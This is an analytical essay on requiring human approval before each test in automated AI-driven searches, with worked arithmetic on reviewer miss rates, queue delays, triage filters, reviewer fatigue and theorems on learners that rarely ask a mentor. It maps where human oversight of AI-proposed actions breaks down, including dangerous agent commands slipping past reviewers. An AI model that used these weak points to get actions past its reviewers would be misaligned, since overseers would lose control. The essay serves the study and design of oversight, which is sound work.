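# Human approval before each test in an automated search, and the limits of reviewers' capacity

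## Why a search might need permission before each test

An automated search is a computer process that repeatedly proposes things to try, tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. Engineers use such searches to find faster programs, chemists to find better reaction conditions, and roboticists to find controllers for their machines. Each proposal is called a candidate, and testing it, for example by running the program or mixing the chemicals, is called an evaluation. In most searches, a bad candidate only wastes the time spent on it. In some, an evaluation could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can undo and that nobody would accept for the sake of what the test might teach them.

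The obvious safeguard is an approval gate, a rule that the search may not evaluate any candidate until a reviewer has approved it. This is probably the right rule for a search that proposes ten candidates a week, but it causes problems for searches that propose thousands or millions.

### How the loop works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a program search from Google DeepMind that shows the loop in a simple form. The user supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and a function that scores solutions. The system picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and prompts a language model with them to write a new version. An evaluator runs the new version on a set of inputs and scores the output. If the program finishes within its time and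 memory limits and gives a valid answer, the system adds it to the database, where it can be picked for later prompts. Otherwise the system discards it. The researchers tried FunSearch on the problem of finding the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

A laboratory can run the same loop with robots in place of the evaluator. Smith, Wong and colleagues report an example in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures. Robots at Ginkgo Bioworks combined the ingredients in plates of tiny wells, incubated them, and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each mixture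 made. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next round. After six rounds, the cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the best earlier recipe.

In both cases the progress comes from the evaluations, because without them the language model's outputs are only guesses. A safeguard that delays evaluations therefore slows the whole search.

### The harmful test, the harmful result and the harmful lesson

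People who worry about automated searches worry about several different things, and an approval gate is an answer to only one of them.

A search might need permission before each test because a single test can do harm. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask how to find good points in a search space "without ever evaluating catastrophic ones". Their example is a robot controller that damages the robot as soon as someone runs it. As a simple benchmark, they suggest finding as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Laboratory accidents can be worse. A spill or broken glassware can lead to toxic exposure, fire or explosion, and *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robot chemists, notes that such accidents have killed people.

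A search can also produce a harmful result when its tests are harmless. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for scientific discoveries that comes up with the recipe for a dangerous new virus. Working out the recipe on a computer hurts nobody. The harm comes if somebody makes the virus, so the risk depends on who gets the recipe.

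Another risk is what the search, or the agents it breeds, may learn along the way. Ecoffet and his co-authors point out that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet produced people who use birth control. A search that breeds learning agents could likewise give them incentives that match neither the designer's aim nor the score. A reviewer who checks only whether each test is safe to run could correctly approve every test and still miss these incentives.

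For the last two dangers, a review at the end of the search can still be in time. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe such a case, in which Google used AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, to search for a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres. The search scored its candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The researchers then checked the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, before Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. No candidate had affected real jobs before the rollout, so it was enough for people to review one program at the end.

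If the score had instead come from the live fleet, every bad candidate would already have run by the time anyone looked at the winner. With a scheduling rule, the damage would probably be some wasted computing, but a search on a chemical reactor would also run every bad candidate before the review. Unless a faithful simulator exists, evaluating a candidate means running the reaction, and a later review can only investigate any accident that has already happened. The search cannot identify catastrophic candidates in advance by its ordinary method, which is to try them.

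### What the reviewer has to predict

Before approving a test, a reviewer sees a description of the candidate, such as source code, a list of concentrations, or a sequence of robot commands. The reviewer has to predict from that what the candidate will do when run.

Judging whether a protocol is safe is harder than checking that it is formally correct. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, calls this difference the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A language model can write a protocol that has no formal mistakes but still causes a runaway reaction, a toxic release or a collision between machines. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a false statement in a text, which is merely undesirable, with a wrong command to a physical laboratory, which can damage equipment or create a hazard.

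In the GPT-5 campaign, software checked each design before the experiment ran. It confirmed that the design had the right plate layout, the right controls and permitted volumes of the available reagents. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the purpose was to keep out designs that look plausible in text but that the robots could not carry out. An approval gate is for deciding whether the laboratory should run an experiment that it can run, and in this campaign there was little reason to make that decision separately for each well.

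To approve a test, a reviewer needs to judge only roughly whether the candidate is dangerous, not how well it will perform. If reviewers could foresee every result, the search would be unnecessary. A biochemist may have no idea which of two mixtures of salts and sugars will yield more protein and still be quite sure that neither will explode. Approval before each test therefore has a fair chance of working when a candidate's description reveals its danger, even if it doesn't reveal its performance. It is much less likely to work when both depend on the same obscure details.

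Novelty makes the trouble worse, and novelty is what people run these searches for. The literature on this concerns open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep generating new things without a fixed goal. Sheth and colleagues call such systems "necessarily unpredictable", and they have a formal definition in mind, which they borrow from earlier work. Let $M_t$ be an observer's model of the system after watching it up to time $t$, let $A_{t'}$ be what the system produces at a later time $t'$, and let $L$ be the observer's prediction error. The system shows novelty if

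$$\forall t<t'\ \ \exists t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t'})]<\mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t^*})]$$

For an observer who stopped learning at time $t$, every future product is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict.

This unpredictability gives less support to pessimism about reviewers than it might seem to, because it follows from the definition and is not a finding about any actual search. It also concerns an observer who has stopped learning. Under the definition's second condition, learnability, an observer who watches for longer gets better at predicting any given later product. A reviewer who keeps studying the search's output would therefore improve, though the definition doesn't guarantee that they would improve fast enough. Finally, the formula is about predicting what the system will produce next, while a reviewer deciding whether to approve a test already has the candidate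 and must predict what it will do.

People judge an unfamiliar thing largely by its likeness to familiar ones, so they have less to go on as a search for novelty moves steadily away from what they know. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a chip circuit from AlphaEvolve that was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next generation of processors. Ecoffet and colleagues recall a harmful surprise from ecology, in which cane toads released in Australia to deal with a pest did great damage and left the pest alone. Even so, they do not think prediction is hopeless. They suggest that open-ended searches may have higher-level regularities that people could learn to exploit, though they say they have few confident recommendations.

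Both papers support human oversight but raise doubts about it. Sheth and colleagues call it critical to have a person in the loop, but concede that people have limited capacity and may misjudge complex products. They also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which a designer has to cap one to have the other two. Under that trade-off, requiring approval before each test means capping speed. Ecoffet and colleagues hope that human guidance could make a search safer but warn that it can be "intractably expensive". Both papers argue from definitions and analogies, and neither measures how well reviewers perform.

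### How many tests real searches run

Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of programs behind their results on the order of a million. The supplement to their paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), gives a figure of about two million for one result, a mathematical construction. Repeating that experiment would take two days, at about twelve programs a second, and cost an estimated $800 to $1,400 in rented computing.

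Novikov and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from the language model, whereas FunSearch used millions. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* likewise reports hundreds or thousands of modifications per task. AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models, gives them more context, and can use about a hundred hours of computing to test one candidate.

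For the protein campaign, Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in six months, or roughly 160 mixtures a day. OpenAI's own page gives higher figures, more than 36,000 on 580 plates. The paper's figures are probably the better ones to use, since its plate counts for the six rounds do add up to 480. (Its mixture counts by round add up to only about 28,000, so even here the last digits deserve little trust.)

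Judging by what the candidates were, practically none of these evaluations were dangerous. FunSearch's candidates were short functions for puzzles about points in grids and items in bins, and they ran under strict time and memory limits. AlphaEvolve's were mostly mathematics, or scheduling rules in a simulator. Some ran on real processors, where a bad candidate would probably have caused a slow calculation. The protein mixtures were 20-microlitre drops made from a set list of reagents, and they produced a standard fluorescent protein. When GPT-5 suggested new reagents, people decided which to buy and add to the list.

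These numbers show how large a search can get, but not how many dangerous candidates a reviewer would meet. That also depends on the base rate, the share of proposed candidates that are dangerous, which the numbers don't estimate. They may also overstate how many tests a reviewer would have to approve. FunSearch could test millions of programs because each test was harmless and took little compute, and a search whose tests could kill someone would presumably run more slowly and choose its tests more carefully. At the small end, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a chemical analysis instrument for a campaign of just 20 injections. A researcher approved the limits of the whole campaign beforehand instead of each injection, but someone could easily have approved all 20 individually.

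The base rate of harmful candidates was close to zero in these examples. When the rate is that low, reviewers will spend almost all their effort on candidates that didn't need review, and the value of requiring approval will depend entirely on how they handle the rare harmful one.

### Capacity, waiting and judgement

An approval gate can fail in three ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

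Reviewer capacity is the number of candidates that reviewers can examine in a day at the depth the judgement needs. If a search proposes more candidates a day than this, the queue grows unless reviewers start to skim. Adding reviewers raises capacity, but the budget limits how many can be added.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily shorten the wait for each approval, and each wait delays the later tests that build on the result. Novikov and colleagues observe that slow evaluations limit how many mutations AlphaEvolve can apply one after another, and slow approvals would have the same effect. AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to produce its improved method for multiplying matrices. If each mutation built on the one before and waited a day for approval, the sequence would take at least 15 days, regardless of the number of reviewers.

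The two laboratory campaigns show how different these limits can be. The protein search ran in six rounds, so requiring approval between rounds would have stopped it only a few times, but reviewers would have had between 1,656 and 7,809 mixtures to check each time. The campaign of Liu and colleagues had almost nothing to review, but during one stretch of nearly eight and a half hours, the researcher sent no message and the agent submitted 13 samples. Requiring approval for every injection could have left the instrument idle for much of that time.

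The remaining limit is how well a careful reviewer with enough time can tell dangerous candidates from safe ones. The miss rate is the share of dangerous candidates that the reviewer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer stops. Either rate is easy to lower alone. For example, refusing every candidate brings the miss rate to zero but ends the search. To keep both rates low, the description of a candidate must contain the signs of danger, and someone must know how to read them. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that this will hold for searches that invent new kinds of learning system, because with current methods even a moderately complex one might take "inordinate human effort" to understand. A reviewer might then be unable to judge even a single candidate reliably after studying it for a month.

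## The arithmetic of approving every test

Suppose a search proposes $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ candidates, about half as many as FunSearch ran for one of its results, and the base rate of dangerous candidates is $p = 1/100{,}000$. The expected number of dangerous candidates is then $Np = 10$. The base rate is invented to show how the quantities are related.

Reviewing a million candidates at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than eight working years for one person. Ten reviewers could finish in ten months, which a well-funded laboratory could afford, so the workload alone does not rule out approving every test. But a minute is very little time to judge an unfamiliar program or reaction, and at an hour each, the same job would take one person 500 working years.

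### How low the miss rate has to be

Let $m$ be the reviewer's miss rate, and assume that every dangerous candidate causes a catastrophe if the reviewer approves it. The expected number of catastrophes is then $Npm$. If the reviewer's misses are also independent of one another, each candidate has a chance $pm$ of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-pm)^N \approx e^{-Npm}$$

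| Miss rate | Expected catastrophes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1 | 37% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

If a search proposes ten dangerous candidates, a reviewer with a 90% chance of catching each one will more likely than not let at least one catastrophe happen. To have a 99% chance of preventing them all, the reviewer can miss only about one dangerous candidate in a thousand.

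How good the reviewer must be depends on the base rate. For a 99% chance of no catastrophe, the miss rate $m$ can be at most about $0.01/(Np)$. If one candidate in a million were dangerous, a miss rate of 1% would be low enough. If one in a thousand were, the miss rate would have to be 0.001%. An operator therefore can't tell how accurate reviewers need to be without knowing the base rate.

It is also hard to tell whether a reviewer meets the standard. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the operator would have to see the reviewer examine about 3,000 dangerous candidates without missing one (since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 5%). The search in the example produces ten, so the operator would have to make up the rest and mix them in with the real candidates. This method is called seeded testing, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends it for people who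 oversee AI agents. Made-up dangers may be easier to spot than the ones a search generates, so even a perfect score on 3,000 of them would leave some doubt.

False alarms are a smaller problem. A reviewer who refuses 1% of harmless candidates stops about 10,000 of them, along with at most ten dangerous ones, so almost every refusal is a mistake. Most searches could probably spare 1% of their candidates, unless reviewers mainly refuse the strange ones, which may include the discoveries the search is meant to find. But people who see a thousand mistaken refusals for each correct one may press the reviewers to be more lenient.

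### Longer reviews and second opinions

One way to lower the miss rate is to spend longer on each candidate. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check work drafted by an AI system. They assume that the chance of an error surviving falls exponentially with review time, towards a floor that more time cannot lower. The same assumption for the miss rate after $t$ minutes gives

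$$m(t) = m_\infty + (1-m_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa t}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the reviewer's skill and $m_\infty$ is the share of dangerous candidates that the reviewer would miss however long they looked. Suppose $m_\infty$ is zero and a one-minute review misses 10%. Each further minute then divides the miss rate by ten, so three minutes are enough to reach 0.1%, and the total workload is 50,000 hours, or 25 working years. That is expensive but possible. If $m_\infty$ is 1%, however, no amount of time is enough. The exponential curve is only a convenient assumption, but some floor seems likely wherever a candidate's description does not reveal its danger.

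Another way is to have several reviewers examine every candidate and let any of them refuse it. If each of three reviewers misses 10%, and their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.1%. The calculation fails if the reviewers have the same blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ whose errors have correlation $\rho$. The share of dangerous cases that both miss is

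$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)}\sqrt{m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In one example, one checker misses 10% and the other 5%. Together they miss 0.5% if their errors are independent, but as much as 5% if the weaker checker also makes all of the better one's mistakes. The individual miss rates therefore leave a tenfold uncertainty in the pair's miss rate.

For the million candidates, two independent reviewers who each miss 10% would raise the chance of no catastrophe from 37% to 90%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the chance would be about 72%. Gorbett and colleagues measured roughly that correlation between the text answers of pairs of AI models judging whether statements were true. If the two reviewers missed exactly the same candidates, the chance would stay at 37%, the same as with one reviewer.

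Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one. By a standard statistical measure, the nine models were worth about two independent judges, while panels of ten people were worth roughly four to six. These figures may not carry over to spotting a runaway reaction, which is a very different task. But reviewers with the same training and textbooks will presumably share some blind spots. Replacing people with AI reviewers may not help for long either, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) presents evidence that AI models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

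One reviewer's misses on different candidates may also be correlated. Suppose all ten dangerous candidates work by the same mechanism, and there is a 10% chance that the reviewer doesn't recognise it. The expected number of catastrophes is still one, but there is now a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance that the reviewer approves all ten. If one catastrophe would end the search anyway, correlated misses are better than independent misses at the same rate.

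A search builds on the candidates that reviewers approved and gets no results from the ones they refused, so its later candidates are not a random sample. Over many generations, it may drift towards kinds of danger that the reviewers do not recognise. A miss rate measured at the start could then be far below the true rate by the end.

### Time spent waiting

Suppose the million candidates come in 1,000 generations of 1,000, and each generation builds on the results of the one before. If each generation waits eight hours for approval, the waits add up to 8,000 hours, or about eleven months. Three reviewers spending a minute on each candidate could read a generation in under six hours. As with AlphaEvolve's chain of mutations, hiring more reviewers would not help if the delay comes from something other than reading, such as a committee that meets once a day.

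The operator could use fewer, larger generations. With 100 generations of 10,000, the waiting falls to 800 hours, as long as there are enough reviewers to read each batch in time. But the search can then adjust based on its results only 100 times instead of 1,000.

When candidates arrive one at a time, they also have to queue behind each other. Bartolucci and Vivo treat a review team as a single queue with random arrivals and use a classical result for the average wait before a review begins:

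$$W=\frac{u}{1-u}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the average review time and $u$ is the load, the share of the team's capacity that the incoming work uses. The variability $c$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If reviews average one minute and $c$ is 1, the wait is one minute at 50% load, nine minutes at 90%, and 99 minutes at 99%. At 100%, when the team has exactly as many hours as the work requires, the queue grows without limit. Waits stay short only if some reviewers are idle some of the time.

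Variation in review times can affect waits as much as load does. Suppose 99 reviews in 100 take a minute and the other takes an hour, for an average of about 1.6 minutes. At 90% load, the average wait is an hour and three quarters. If every review took exactly 1.6 minutes, it would be seven minutes. The candidates that need an hour are presumably the ones for which the approval gate exists, so reviewing them properly will hold up all the others. An operator could send the long cases to a separate reviewer if someone can identify them early. If the search submits candidates in bursts, waits will be longer than the formula gives.

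A long queue can also change how people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down examines an item only if its apparent risk is above

$$\pi^*=\frac{\theta}{\kappa L_e}$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of the delay that a unit of review time causes for everything else in the queue, and $L_e$ is the loss if an error escapes. As the queue gets busier, $\theta$ rises. The reviewer then passes more items without looking and spends less time on the rest. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar conclusion about automated systems that refer doubtful cases to human experts. Their cost-minimising policy refers fewer cases as the backlog grows. Beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, they find, no policy can both maintain safety standards and stop the queue from growing forever.

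Both models assign a penalty to errors and a penalty to delay, then minimise the sum. An approval gate for catastrophes is not supposed to accept more errors in exchange for less delay. If $L_e$ is enormous, the threshold stays close to zero unless the queue is nearly out of control, and the right response to a backlog is to let the search wait. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats an action as denied if no operator can review it in time, so overload causes delay instead of danger. But the formula may still describe what reviewers do, because a reviewer with 400 requests waiting and an impatient manager feels the delay directly, while the catastrophe is only a remote possibility.

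### What triage does to the miss rate

Triage reduces the queue by letting an automatic filter release the candidates that look harmless and pass the rest to a person, which is called escalation. Suppose the filter misses a share $f$ of the dangerous candidates, and the person misses a share $h$ of the dangerous ones that the filter escalates. A dangerous candidate gets through if the filter releases it, or if the filter escalates it and the person approves it. The overall miss rate is

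$$m=f+(1-f)h$$

With $f$ at 5% and $h$ at 10%, this is 14.5%, which is worse than the 10% for a person who reviews everything. It lowers the chance of no catastrophe in the example from 37% to 23%. Adding the filter makes the system less safe because it can release candidates that no person will review.

The same filter would make the system safer if the person still examined every candidate and either could refuse it. The combined miss rate would then be 0.5% if their errors were independent. If the person would also miss everything that the filter misses, this rate would rise to 5%. The same overlap would lower the miss rate under triage from 14.5% to 10%, because the only dangerous candidates released by the filter would be ones the person would have approved anyway. But having both examine everything saves no human time, and saving time is usually the reason for using a filter.

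Triage can save much of the reviewer's time. If the filter escalates 1% of the harmless candidates, the reviewer sees about 10,000 candidates instead of a million. At a minute each, that takes 167 hours instead of 16,700. The reviewer could instead spend ten minutes on each and still finish within a year. About one in 1,000 of these candidates would be dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 without triage.

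A person who sees less may well miss less. If $h_0$ is the person's miss rate when reviewing everything, triage lowers the overall miss rate whenever

$$h<\frac{h_0-f}{1-f}$$

With $h_0$ at 10% and $f$ at 5%, the reviewer's miss rate on the escalated candidates has to be below about 5.3%. That seems achievable with ten times as long for each candidate. However, the overall miss rate can never fall below $f$, so even with a perfect reviewer it would be 5%, and the chance of no catastrophe would be 61%. For a 99% chance, the filter would have to miss no more than one dangerous candidate in a thousand.

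Triage is more attractive when unaided review is poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which human review caught 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands and an automatic classifier caught 89%. At those rates, triage would catch more than unaided review even if the person missed 84% of the dangerous commands that reached them.

A learned filter needs examples of danger, which are scarce when danger is rare. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Trial without Error* that a person might have to watch a video-game agent for 110 days to collect enough examples of one very simple kind of forbidden move.

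### A reviewer who tires

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's miss rate as fixed, or as depending only on the time spent on each candidate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who gets worse with every review. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counts the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. A filter made of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews is

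$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\ell-k)\bigr)$$

The reviewer is perfect for the first $k$ reviews, which Turan calls the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each review, until the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five. Turan lowers the threshold step by step to find the best share of actions to escalate.

| Capacity $k$ | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
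|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action to the reviewer is worse in each case, because the safe actions use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who has to judge all 125 actions judges about the last 60 at 20% reliability. Escalating too few is also a problem, because the filter then lets dangerous actions run.

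Turan is clear that this result is about a model, not people. Its shape follows from an assumed fatigue curve that nobody fitted to real reviewers. The curve is also steep, falling 80 percentage points in 40 reviews. Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who assume a short warm-up followed by an S-shaped decline in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They also cite a study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. With a decline that gentle, there would be much less reason to hold anything back from the reviewer.

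The result also depends on the order of review. In the simulation, safe actions come before some of the dangerous ones and tire the reviewer out. If the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, escalating more would never do harm under Turan's formula. The extra actions would come last, where they could not affect the earlier reviews, and even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous ones, while running them automatically catches none. A reviewer can't reorder the requests of a coding agent that needs an answer before it can continue. But a search that submits a thousand candidates at a time could easily sort them by risk score, so this objection to reviewing everything is weaker for searches.

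Sorting doesn't give reviewers more attention, though. A reviewer who spends a minute on each candidate gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. With a capacity of 25 and full recovery overnight, Turan's formula gives an average miss rate of about 73% if the dangerous candidates are spread evenly through the day, so around seven of the ten in the example would get through. Stopping at 25 a day would keep the reviewer fresh, but the job would then take 40,000 working days, or about 160 years. These figures would be much less extreme if reviewers tired more gradually.

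Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because a language model played all three roles, these figures do not measure how much people disagree. But if people disagree roughly as much, a miss rate depends partly on whose idea of danger counts as correct. This problem is probably less serious for true catastrophes than for actions that merely ought to need approval.

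### Load that keeps growing

A review team that copes this year may not cope next year. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for meaningful review as

$$V\times L\le C$$

where $V$ is the number of items submitted in a period, $L$ is the reviewer time that each one needs, and $C$ is the reviewer time available. As evidence that overloaded reviewers skim, Naito cites patent offices, where examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours for each application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

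Naito's main result concerns a load $V\times L$ that grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, as it does when an institution hires a few more people every year. If the load starts at $W_0$ and grows at rate $g$, and capacity starts at $C_0$ and grows each year by a fraction $a$ of its starting level, the load overtakes capacity at the time $t^*$ when

$$W_0(1+g)^{t^*}=C_0(1+at^*)$$

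Reviewers always fall behind eventually if their workload compounds while their number grows linearly. Suppose the search proposes a million candidates a year, which take about 16,700 hours to review at one minute each, and ten reviewers supply 20,000 hours. If the workload grows by 30% a year and the operator hires no one, the team falls behind after eight months. If the operator adds two reviewers every year, it falls behind after just under two years.

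One-off improvements give reviewers surprisingly little extra time. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the point at which the load exceeds capacity by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load, which a good filter might achieve, postpones it by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate helps more, nearly doubling the time left. The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, and the growth rates are assumptions. Reviewers could keep up indefinitely if their capacity also grew by 30% a year, but it is hard to add trained people that quickly.

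The result assumes that the institution cannot control how much arrives for review, which is not true of most searches. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit, and explicitly leaves out cases such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload. The operator of a search likewise decides how many candidates the search proposes and can slow it down. For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer and a requirement to delay work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. A patent office that capped its examiners' hours would still have to deal with a growing pile of applications, but nobody is entitled to a review of the candidates a search proposes.

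Slowing the search also reduces the number of dangerous candidates. If the operator reviews 100,000 candidates instead of a million, the expected number of dangerous ones falls from ten to one, and reviewers can miss 1% of dangerous candidates and still have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The same reviewers would also have ten times as long for each candidate. But the operator would lose whatever the other 900,000 tests would have discovered, and an operator with competitors may not be willing to accept that.

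Naito's premise would hold again for an outside body, such as a regulator or a laboratory that runs experiments for anyone, if it had to approve tests from many operators. Each operator could slow its own search, but would have little reason to do so just to shorten a queue it shares with everyone else.

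## Theorems on how rarely a learner can ask and still avoid catastrophe

Reviewers could keep up with a growing search if the program running it learned from their answers and so needed to ask about an ever smaller share of its candidates. Researchers in learning theory have proved several results about when such a program can stay safe.

### A learner with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model a learner that acts for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it receives an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. It can choose an action $y_t$ itself, or it can ask a mentor and take the action the mentor recommends, $\pi^m(x_t)$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all the rounds gives the chance of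 avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

A regret of 0 means the learner is as safe as the mentor. A regret of 1 means the learner is certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The learner never observes its payoffs. After a round without a catastrophe, nobody can tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The learner gets information only from the mentor's answers.

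In an approval gate, the input is a candidate's description, the two actions are to test or skip it, and the mentor is the reviewer. A gate that sends every candidate to the reviewer has zero regret but needs $T$ queries. Plaut and colleagues look for a learner whose regret and share of rounds spent asking both go to zero as $T$ grows.

This goal is stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which requires the average loss per round to approach zero but allows the total to keep growing. For catastrophes the total matters, because even a tiny average risk adds up over a million rounds.

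### Why asking rarely fails in the worst case

The first theorem is negative. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then whatever the learner does, there are situations in which its expected regret approaches 1:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\ \sup_{\mu,\pi^m}\ \mathbb{E}[R_T]=1$$

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues construct a hard case. They draw inputs at random from between 0 and 1 and divide that range into $f$ equal sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides which of the two actions is right there. The right action carries no risk, while the wrong one carries a small risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. $L$ is the maximum rate at which the risk can change between nearby inputs. Because the risk is zero at every edge, neighbouring sections can have different right actions without a sudden jump in risk, so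 a learner that asks about one section learns nothing about the next.

The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than the number of rounds. Most sections then receive no query, and in those the learner can only guess and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds a risk of only about $L/f$, but the number of wrong actions grows in proportion to $T$. Apart from constants, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $(1-L/f)^T$, which goes to zero as $T/f$ grows. The mentor knows all the right answers and runs no risk.

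For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 queries and 20,000 sections, with $L=1$. Even if the learner never queries the same section twice, it has no information about 10,000 of them. Those sections contain about 500,000 inputs, and the learner gets about 250,000 of them wrong. Each mistake has an average one in 80,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is about three, and the chance of having none is 4%.

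The theorem applies only if the share of queries falls towards zero. A learner that kept querying 10% of inputs would do much better in this kind of example. With $L=1$ and twice as many sections as queries, it would have about a 73% chance of avoiding catastrophe, however long it ran.

The theorem is also difficult to apply to an approval gate because its proof allows either action to be the dangerous one, whereas in a search it is normally safe to skip a candidate. A learner that skips everything never causes a catastrophe or needs to ask, but it also never discovers anything.

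Suppose instead that skipping is always safe, and the coin toss decides only whether testing is safe in a given section. Among the sections it has not asked about, the learner cannot test safe ones without testing about as many dangerous ones. To keep the total risk low, it must skip nearly every candidate in those sections. Since it has asked about very few sections, it therefore skips nearly all the harmless candidates too. In the worst case, a search that rarely asks must either accept a high risk of catastrophe or almost stop testing.

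### When asking rarely is enough

The second main theorem is positive, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. The hard case above satisfies it, so local generalisation alone isn't enough.

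The other assumption is that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "test if the temperature is below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the hotter of two temperatures and refuses the cooler one. In the hard case, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and so grows without limit.

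If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated, meaning that no region may receive more than $1/\sigma$ times the probability it would have if inputs were spread evenly. If an adversary picks the inputs one by one, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity.

Simplicity without local generalisation isn't enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove this for a mentor who takes one action inside a single unknown interval and the other action everywhere else. If the interval is narrow, a learner that rarely asks will probably miss it, and without local generalisation a single wrong action there can be catastrophic.

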